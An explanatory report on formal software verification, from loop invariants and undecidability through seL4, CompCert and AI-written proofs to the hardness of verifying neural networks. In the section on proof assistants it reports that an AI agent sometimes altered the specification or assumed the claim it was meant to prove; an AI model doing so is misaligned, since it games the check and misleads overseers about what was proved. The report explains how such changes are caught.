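Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. If the property is true, the set of reachable states is always a suitable invariant, but it may be too complicated to write down. The method is sound, but a failed check can mean either that the system is unsafe or that the invariant is too weak.

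### Preconditions, postconditions and loops

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a system for reasoning about programs. It uses a precondition, which must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards, like the input and output conditions in the reactor trip's specification. For the repaired midpoint, the precondition is a ≤ b and the postcondition is that the result equals ⌊(a + b)/2⌋. Whoever calls the code has to guarantee the precondition.

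For code without loops, a tool can work backwards from the postcondition. If x must be greater than 10 after the program adds 3 to it, x must be greater than 7 beforehand. A loop may repeat any number of times, so the proof also needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every pass.

*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) gives an example in which x starts at 0 and y at 100. On each pass the program adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y, and it stops when y is zero or less. The postcondition is x > y. The invariant is 5x + 3y = 300, and proving the postcondition takes three checks:

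1. The invariant holds at the start, because 5 × 0 + 3 × 100 = 300.
2. Each pass preserves it, because 5x increases by 15 and 3y decreases by 15.
3. When the loop stops, y ≤ 0, so 5x is at least 300 and x is at least 60, which is greater than y.

With these starting values there is only one run, so a single test would be enough. But if y starts at any positive whole number N, the same argument works with 3N in place of 300, so it covers infinitely many runs. Like Bentley's proof, the argument assumes mathematical integers, so a real program would also need a proof that x never overflows.

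These checks do not show that the loop ever stops. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune 30GB music players froze for 24 hours because of a loop that converted a count of days into a year. According to the University of Washington notes, the loop repeatedly subtracted a year's worth of days, but when exactly 366 days remained in a leap year, it subtracted nothing and repeated forever. A proof that at most 365 days remain when the loop ends would still have been valid. To prove that a loop ends, an engineer finds a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever, such as y in the example above. In the Zune's loop, the number of days does not decrease when it is 366, so trying to prove that the loop ends would have exposed the fault.

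Tools can generate most of these checks and pass them to a solver, but Miné notes in *Introduction* that people still have to supply loop invariants and function specifications, which is impractical for large programs. Researchers now train language models to suggest invariants. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, provided a sound solver makes the checks.

### Why no algorithm can verify every program

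No verifier can give the right answer for every program and every specification. The proof starts with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose an algorithm H could decide this for every program. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If H predicts that the program would stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that the program would run for ever, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

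No tool can decide, for every possible controller, whether it will ever open a moving train's doors. For any program Q, we could build a controller that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, opens the doors while the train is moving. This controller opens the doors exactly when Q finishes, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that the same obstacle applies to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

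Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that can decide whether any given program is correct, but it doesn't prevent a proof that a particular program is correct. Engineers usually write programs that work for a reason they can explain. The theorem also applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real controller has finitely many states, so a search through all of them could in principle settle any question about it, though usually not in practice.

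Practical verifiers work around the theorem by accepting only restricted kinds of system, sometimes answering "unknown", or asking a person for help.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot invented in the 1970s, runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The simplest description is an interval. A lecture by Miné, in *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*, uses a loop in which X starts anywhere from 0 to 10 and Y starts at 100. As long as X is at least 0, the program subtracts 1 from X and adds 10 to Y. Interval analysis collects the values that each variable could have at the top of the loop:

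| Stage of the analysis | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 0 to 10 | 100 |
| After one pass | −1 to 10 | 100 to 110 |
| After two passes | −1 to 10 | 100 to 120 |
| After widening | −1 to 10 | 100 or more |

The interval for X soon stops changing, but the upper limit for Y rises by 10 each time. The analyser then applies "widening", which replaces a growing limit with infinity. Another pass changes nothing, so the analysis ends with intervals that contain every value the variables can take. Widening also lets the analysis finish when the program never does. Cousot (2009) gives the example of a program that sets x to 1 and adds 1 for ever. Interval analysis with widening soon shows that x is always at least 1.

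If the program stores Y in eight bits, the analyser will falsely warn that Y might exceed 255. The loop runs at most 11 times, so Y never exceeds 210. The analyser misses this because it tracks a separate interval for each variable, which doesn't record that Y can be large only when X has become small. A more detailed analysis could track combinations of variables and find that Y + 10X always stays between 100 and 200. Since X is never below −1, this limits Y to 210 and removes the false alarm. Such analyses take more time and memory.

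Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, describes the method as sound, automatic and certain to finish, but incomplete because it can raise false alarms. It suits general faults such as overflows and divisions by zero, which need no separate specification, and is much less suited to proving that a controller does what its designers intended. Too many false alarms make an analyser useless in practice, so some tools, such as Astrée, specialise in one kind of program and aim to raise no false alarms on it. The aircraft, car and space industries use such analysers routinely.

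### Proof assistants

A person using a proof assistant can state and prove almost any mathematical claim about a program, including that the midpoint repair works at every width. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, describes proof assistants ranging from those that only check a detailed human proof to powerful automatic provers that need occasional guidance.

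The program that checks the steps has to be trustworthy, and *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two designs for keeping the trusted part small. Some proof assistants, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), record the whole proof in elementary steps, so a sceptic can write a separate program to check it. Assistants with the LCF architecture discard the steps to save memory. They treat theorems as a protected data type that only a small kernel can create, and the kernel contains only the rules of logic. A sceptic has to trust this kernel because there is no record of the proof to check.

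Even small kernels have faults. Lean, a popular proof assistant, records its proofs and has several independent checkers. Disagreements between the checkers expose faults that no single checker would catch (Lean, 2026). In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults that could let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any claim follows. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, according to Lean's release notes. Someone used the other to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated fault in it (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*). Independent checkers therefore protect less well against someone who looks for faults in each of them than against accidental errors.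 In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro is trying to prove a Lean checker correct within Lean itself, and this work has already uncovered one soundness fault.

No proof assistant can prove every true claim about programs, for the same reason that no algorithm can verify every program. If every such claim had a proof, a computer could generate all possible proofs in turn until it found one for a given claim or its negation, and this would solve the halting problem. In practice, people usually reach the limit of human effort first, because someone has to find the proof and revise it whenever the program changes.

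AI has reduced that effort. For *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) wrote specifications for a small solver and had an AI agent write the program and its proofs in Rocq. This was much faster than writing the proofs by hand, though Spiwack thought writing the program by hand without proofs would have been faster still. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack's early versions left parts out.

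People still need to check the specification. Paulson warns that proofs mean nothing if the definitions or the theorem statement are wrong, and that this is a major concern for theorems about the real world. An AI agent can make the problem worse. Spiwack's agent sometimes altered the specification or assumed a claim it was supposed to prove. Because a proof assistant will accept a valid proof of an altered specification, Spiwack recommends keeping the most important statements separate from the proofs so that a person can easily see any change to them.

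## What have proofs established about real software, and what did they leave out?

Engineers have proved important properties of an operating system kernel, a compiler, Airbus flight-control software and the software of a driverless metro line. For decades such proofs took years of expert work or suited only one narrow kind of program, but in 2026 AI systems wrote much larger proofs in weeks. Verified software has still failed, mostly because of something the proof assumed or left out.

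### Four landmark proofs

An operating system's kernel controls memory and hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what its specification allows, for every input. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, one person verified roughly two lines of C per working day. Klein's team spent nearly half of that time on reusable tools and methods, and estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take six person-years. While proving the C code, they found 160 faults, only 16 of which had been revealed by testing and early use.

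The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by proving automatically that the compiled code matches the C. Functional correctness also does not cover how long operations take, so one program might still learn another's secrets by measuring those times.

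Xavier Leroy and colleagues dealt with the compiler problem more generally by writing CompCert, a C compiler, and proving in Rocq that the machine code it produces behaves only as the source program allows. This took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The theorem applies only to source programs whose behaviour the C language defines, so it guarantees nothing about a program that, for example, reads past the end of an array, which C leaves undefined. The German engine maker MTU has used CompCert to compile the software that controls emergency diesel generators in nuclear power stations.

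In 2003, the analyser Astrée proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors, such as overflows, divisions by zero or accesses outside an array. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer and raised no false alarms. An earlier version of Astrée, not yet adapted to flight-control programs, had raised about 1,200 false alarms on a similar program. Engineers tell Astrée the range of each sensor reading and the longest time the system runs without a restart, and the proof holds only within those limits.

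Paris Metro line 14 has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract specification, add detail in stages until they reach code, and prove at each stage that the new version satisfies the previous one. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, published figures for the project in 2006. Tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada code from 115,000 lines of B. Tools also proved about 92% of the 27,800 required statements automatically, and proving the rest took about seven person-months. The developers did no unit testing (testing of each small part separately), and Abrial reported that no one had found a fault in the proved software since. The proof did not cover hardware faults. To catch those, the system's computers attach a check code to every variable and bring the trains to a safe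 state if a code is wrong.

| Software | Property proved | Code covered | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does only what its specification allows | 8,700 lines of C | 20 person-years |
| CompCert | Compiled programs behave as their source allows | A C compiler, written mostly in Rocq | 3 person-years |
| Airbus A340 flight control | No run-time errors | 132,000 lines of C | 80 minutes of computing, after years of work on the analyser |
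| Paris Metro line 14 | The code meets its B specification | 86,000 lines of Ada | 7 person-months on the proofs that tools could not find |

The effort a proof takes depends more on the property being proved than on the size of the program. In less than two hours, Astrée analyzed 15 times as much code as the seL4 proof covered, because it proved only that certain general faults were absent. A flight-control program with no run-time errors could still move the rudder the wrong way.

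### How certification standards treat proof

A proof is more useful to a developer if the certifier accepts it in place of other work. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the avionics standard DO-178C, lets applicants replace some of the usual reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must write the specification in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify every assumption and show that the method is sound.

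A proof has no test cases, so test coverage measures such as MC/DC do not apply to it. DO-333 instead requires the applicant to show that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unrequested functions.

Applicants must still test the compiled program on the aircraft's own type of computer, because a proof about a model of the computer cannot show that the model is right. If the proof is about the source code, they must also show that compiling it preserved the proven property. Airbus had obtained this kind of credit before DO-333 existed. For some A380 software, its engineers used a tool called Caveat to prove individual C functions correct and skipped the unit tests for those functions.

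European railways used EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023. EN 50128 grades software by safety integrity level, from 0 to 4, and rates how suitable each technique is at each level. The 2011 edition recommends formal proof at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4. A developer who does not use a highly recommended technique must justify the alternative. Proof is therefore never compulsory, and even at level 4 the standard calls for testing as well.

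Neither standard gives a probability of failure for proved software, so the assessor still has to judge how likely it is that the specification and assumptions are right.

### Proofs written by AI

By early 2026, AI agents could write proofs that had previously taken experts months. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq describes asking an agent to adapt an existing proof to another part of the compiler. The agent wrote 7,800 lines of Rocq in about four days, while the developer pointed it to the next task and occasionally explained an argument in words. The developer had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

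The agent worked by writing part of a proof, running the proof assistant, reading the error messages and trying again, often overnight without supervision.

The next step was to verify large numbers of existing programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that "fuzzes" programs by feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to make them crash. To fuzz a library, its developers write entry points, small programs that pass the input to part of the library.

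The team turned these entry points into theorems. Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points and show that each behaves properly on every input up to 64 megabytes, whereas testing would run it on millions of inputs. The number of possible inputs up to that size has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proper behavior as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code).

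The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple instruction set. Working with compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler, but makes the proofs very long. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, they total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

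Claude also found hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write outside the memory set aside for them.

The guarantee is narrower than seL4's because a decompression library could meet a no-crash specification and still return the wrong file every time. For one such component, the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger property that the code follows the published standard for the format. According to OpenNET, the proofs do not cover faults caused by running several threads at once, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) or malfunctioning hardware.

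Most people also run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) addresses part of this gap with a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. Glibc, the standard library that such programs usually rely on, makes even a simple one harder to verify. Before the program's own code starts, glibc compares pieces of text using a 316-instruction routine that it selects to suit the processor. The equivalent routine in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions.

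Leip's theorem covers every run, but it allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, as long as it does nothing else forbidden. It also assumes one specific model of processor, an operating system that never refuses memory requests, and no outside interference with the program.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof about the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents then searched for proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. This check prevents an agent from altering the specification, as Spiwack's sometimes did.

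The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and a mathematical description of the machine code that most phones use. The agents proved properties including forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after an attacker has broken into it.

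*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that says the project took four weeks. It found no new weaknesses in Signal. When the researchers tried older versions with known weaknesses, the system identified the weaknesses and could not verify those versions. This is a useful check on the specifications, because a specification that was too weak would have let the faulty versions pass.

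This proof also covers only part of the product. The agents verified a test program built around Signal's code for one-to-one conversations, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists omissions including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical effects of a computation, such as its timing or power use.

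Both projects were about security, and neither involved software that controls machinery. The techniques should also work on control software, since it too runs as machine code. A certifier would have to trust the proof checker, the description of the machine and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

### Faults in verified software

Two studies looked for faults in software that others had already proved correct. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

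CompCert did much better than the other compilers. The researchers found six faults that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, which reads and simplifies the source program. Leroy's team had not yet proved that part correct. The researchers also found two cases in which a proved part produced unusable instructions. After Leroy's team fixed these faults and extended the proof, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code. The researchers found faults in the middle stages, which optimise the program, of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's, which the proof covered.

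*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 faults, some of which could crash a server or lose data. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Three were in specifications, 11 in the unproved code that connects the systems to the network, disk and operating system, and two in verification tools.

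### Errors in the specification

Wi-Fi's WPA2 security standard shows how a proof can remain true while the system fails. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this "four-way handshake" keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that worked against almost every Wi-Fi device:

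1. The access point sends the third message, and the phone installs the key and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that numbers its packets.

The counter matters because WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet's number. When the counter restarts, the phone uses the same stream for two different packets. Let P₁ and P₂ be the two packets, K the stream, and ⊕ the operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The attacker sees P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K, and combining them cancels K:

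(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who knows or can guess one packet can work out the other. The attacker never learns the key, so the attack does not contradict the 2005 proof. The specification required the key to stay secret but did not require the phone to install it only once, and the mathematical model had no installation step.

The same kind of gap occurs in safety-critical software that nobody has proved correct. In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind. Its software was designed to prevent the pilots from braking with the engines or raising the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) in flight. It detected a landing when there was enough weight on both main wheel assemblies or, for the spoilers only, when the wheels were turning fast enough. The left wheels touched down about nine seconds after the right ones, and the wheels turned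 too slowly on the wet runway, so the spoilers and engine braking came on late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met the specification would have succeeded.

Proof can expose some specification errors, because a vague or contradictory requirement is hard to formalise, but it cannot show that a clear and consistent requirement is wrong for landing on a wet runway in a shifting wind. Finding that kind of error requires people who know how aircraft land, as well as simulation and experience in service.

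### Errors in the model of the environment

A program depends on a processor, an operating system, a network and other equipment, and a proof about the program has to describe how they behave. Two faults in the CompCert compiler arose because its proof relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted a size limit. The compiler produced instructions containing numbers too large for the 16 bits available. The next tool in the chain rejected these instructions, so compilation failed instead of producing a wrong program.

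Most of the faults Fonseca's team found were also at the boundary between proved and unproved code. The proved part of Verdi, one of the three systems, assumed that user requests would arrive as sent. The unproved code that packed requests into messages did not separate them properly, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. Another fault could lose data if the computer crashed while Verdi was replacing its saved copy.

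The proofs still helped the researchers decide where to look for bugs. Once a protocol is proved correct, testers can concentrate on the assumptions and the much smaller amount of code around it. Fonseca's team wrote tools to do this, including one that tested the connecting code by causing failures in the network and file system.

For safety-critical systems, the environment includes the physical world. A model of a reactor trip system might assume that a broken sensor reads zero. If the real sensor keeps sending its last normal reading after it breaks, the system may never order a shutdown, even though the proof about the model is still valid.

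### Errors in the tools

The two tool faults in Fonseca's study affected IronFleet, a verified system from Microsoft. One was in the program that runs the verifier and collects its results. That program could report that an incorrect program had passed. Faults in the kernels of proof assistants, such as those Lean's developers fixed in July 2026, are more serious in principle because they can affect every proof, but ordinary proofs rarely trigger them.

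The software that runs a verified program can fail too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a researcher used Claude to help fuzz a version of zlib that its developers had written and verified in Lean. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two faults outside what the proofs cover. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The other let an attacker stop the program from working.

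A fault in a shared tool has wide effects, but fixing it benefits all the tool's users. Specifications usually have to be right for each product separately, so they become a greater concern as the number of verified programs grows.

### Has the bottleneck moved to the specification?

In September 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced that an AI model had translated one of the company's programs into Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others replied that nobody knew what such proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification thought the critics were partly right. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they argued that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions.

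An AI's model of a program may not match the program. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent. etcd uses a protocol called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The model passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

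The other concern is that a specification can be true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark of tools that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one tool the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool's translation required x to be a non-negative whole number, and no such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

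The same mistake in the reactor trip would be a specification that applies only when the temperature is both above and below its limit. Every program would meet it, including one that never shuts the reactor down. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Using a second AI to judge the specifications helps only partly, since AI judges missed a quarter of the bad ones in a study of program specifications.

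One reply is that people have much less to review than before. Leip argues that no one needs to read the proofs, that many programs can share one checker and one model of the processor, and that the statements about each program are far shorter than their proofs. DeepMind's figures support this, since the trusted lines make up only 0.4% of the Signal development. But those 26,000 lines are still three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of them could weaken the result.

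Developers can also choose properties that need little specification. Anthropic and Theorem did not have to decide what each of 123 libraries should do, because almost no program should crash, and the libraries' developers had already written the entry points. Such properties work well for security, where memory errors cause many of the worst vulnerabilities. They help less with a flight-control program, whose most important requirements concern how the aircraft should move.

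Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes writing one specification for a whole class of tasks. Its example is translating material from Rocq to Lean. People define once what counts as a faithful translation, and a program generates the exact specification for each item. Theorem reports that this was 350 times faster than verifying the translations by hand. The human effort doesn't grow with the number of items, but only because the original already determines what a correct result is, and new safety-critical software often has no such original.

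When a model describes an existing program, engineers can test it against that program before proving anything. For *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They compared each copy with the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent had to review each function before it counted. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed. The work produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Anthropic and Theorem tested a formal description of part of Python in a similar way. OpenNET reports that the two organizations' verified interpreter agreed with CPython 99.95% of the time on more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known special cases.

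These comparisons check only a sample of inputs. A proof that starts from the compiled program avoids this problem, as long as its description of the processor is correct. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes both approaches on the software of a blockchain (a shared financial ledger). A proof about one feature's design could not catch faults in code that departed from that design. For another feature, a proof about the code itself exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary AI review had missed.

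Human review remains necessary, and good tools can make it easier. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes verifying the mathematics of VEIL, a cryptographic system. A mistake in the definitions that the team had to trust made one theorem weaker than the claim in their paper, although Claude had proved the stronger version along the way. The team found most such problems only after building a tool that laid out the definitions and theorems for easy review, and they advise others to build one early.

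## Why do enumeration and proof become infeasible for neural networks?

An image has too many possible values to enumerate, and a neural network can divide its inputs into too many regions for a proof to cover one by one. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, nobody can write the specification either. An ordinary trained network is easy to verify in one way, because it multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order without loops and so always stops. Bollig (2026) proves in *Verification of Neural Networks* that, for the most common type of network, an algorithm can in principle settle a broad class of questions.

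### The number of possible inputs

A small 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Almost all of them look like random static, so an engineer might check only those very close to a real photograph. If no pixel in the photograph is pure black or white, and each can keep its value or move one level up or down, that still leaves 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Checking a billion of them a second would take more than 10³⁵⁷ years.

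Enumeration can handle narrower sets of changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green changes a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. In the 28 by 28 image, there are only 784 × 255 = 199,920 ways to change one pixel, so a computer can quickly try them all. But there are about 20 billion ways to change two pixels and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ ways to change three.

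Testing a network that takes five physical quantities as inputs, with ten values of each in every combination, requires 10⁵ = 100,000 runs. A network that takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values, so the same test would require 10³⁰⁷² runs. Even two values per input would require about 10⁹²⁵ runs.

A grid also leaves gaps between its points. An engineer can close them with a known bound on how fast the output changes, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, and the output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input. If the ten grid values for each input are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, every possible input value is within 0.05 of one of them. So the output anywhere is within 0.05L of the output at some grid point. If L is 2 and every grid output is on the safe side of its limit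 by more than 0.1, the network is safe for every input in the range. With five inputs, this proof takes 100,000 runs.

This does not help with 3,072 inputs. If the grid outputs are safe by a margin m, the engineer needs slightly more than L/(2m) values per input, and the number of runs is that figure raised to the power 3,072. A smaller L reduces the number of values per input but not the exponent. The limit is more useful close to a single image, where one run with margin m proves the output safe for every image in which no pixel differs by m/L or more. However, quick methods of calculating L usually overestimate it, which makes m/L very small.

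### How a network divides its inputs into regions

Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLUs. Each ReLU multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z). It is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. For a given set of "on" ReLUs, the whole network reduces to one linear formula.

Bollig gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and three ReLUs:

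0.24 · ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84 · ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97 · ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to compute roughly the larger of the two numbers. Suppose an engineer wants to use it for this purpose on readings from 0 to 100. Three ReLUs have eight on-off combinations, but only three of them cover a region of this range:

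| Readings | ReLUs that are on | Output minus the larger reading |
|---|---|---|
| y is at least as large as x | first and second | −0.69 to 0.07 |
| y is smaller than x but more than about 9% of it | all three | −0.69 to 0.07 |
| y is less than about 9% of x | first and third | −0.52 to 7.90 |

The error is linear in each region, so its largest and smallest values are at the region's corners. The three regions have five different corners in total, and checking them proves the error limits for every pair of readings, including fractions. It also shows that the network returns 107.9 when x is 100 and y is 0, a fault that the three sample inputs did not reveal.

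Splitting the problem into a case for each on-off combination of ReLUs becomes slow because n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz et al. (2017) report in *Reluplex* that this approach is practical only for very small networks.

The number of inputs limits how many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur. In a network with one layer of ReLUs, each ReLU switches at a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, one for each combination that occurs. With n boundaries and d inputs, there are at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

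| Inputs | Most regions possible with one layer of 300 ReLUs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | 20 billion |
| 300 or more | 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Further layers divide each region again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maximum number of regions grows roughly as n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h layers of n ReLUs. For five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, this is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

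Real networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) finds that the total number of regions typically stays far below the maximum throughout training. But *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a way to set up even a network only four ReLUs wide so that each added layer doubles the number of regions.

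The invariant for the train doors made it unnecessary to check every case. A neural network's weights come from fitting data, so nobody has a comparable explanation of why the network works on which to base a proof.

### Verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved that no algorithm can verify every ReLU network in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. This limit applies even to algorithms that avoid checking the regions.

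The conjecture is about a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as this one from Bollig's notes:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

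The proof turns any such formula into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not A" becomes 1 − a.
2. The clause "A or B or C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
3. The network adds up the results for the clauses. Here the total is 3 exactly when all three clauses are true.
4. Because inputs can also be fractions, the network has an extra output for each one, such as ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5. This is zero only when a is 0 or 1.

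The specification to verify is that the total never equals 3 while all the extra outputs are zero. The counterexamples to it are exactly the solutions to the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore make it possible to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

The fourth step comes from a later version of the proof. The original used a different check, which an input of 0.5 also passes. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this proof and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

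The P ≠ NP conjecture is that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. Most computer scientists believe it, but it was still unsettled in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

Some variants are hard too. Froese and colleagues show that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer, and that the same is true of estimating it to within any fixed factor for networks with two. They also show that, under a stronger conjecture, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than going through all the regions.

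Using AI to write the proofs does not avoid the problem either. If NP differs from coNP, as most computer scientists also expect, then some safe networks have no proof of safety short enough to be practical, so an AI could not find one.

### What worst-case hardness does not imply

NP-completeness means that some networks are probably hard to verify, but it does not identify which ones. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet solvers regularly handle very large formulas, such as the one in the bounded model-checking example.

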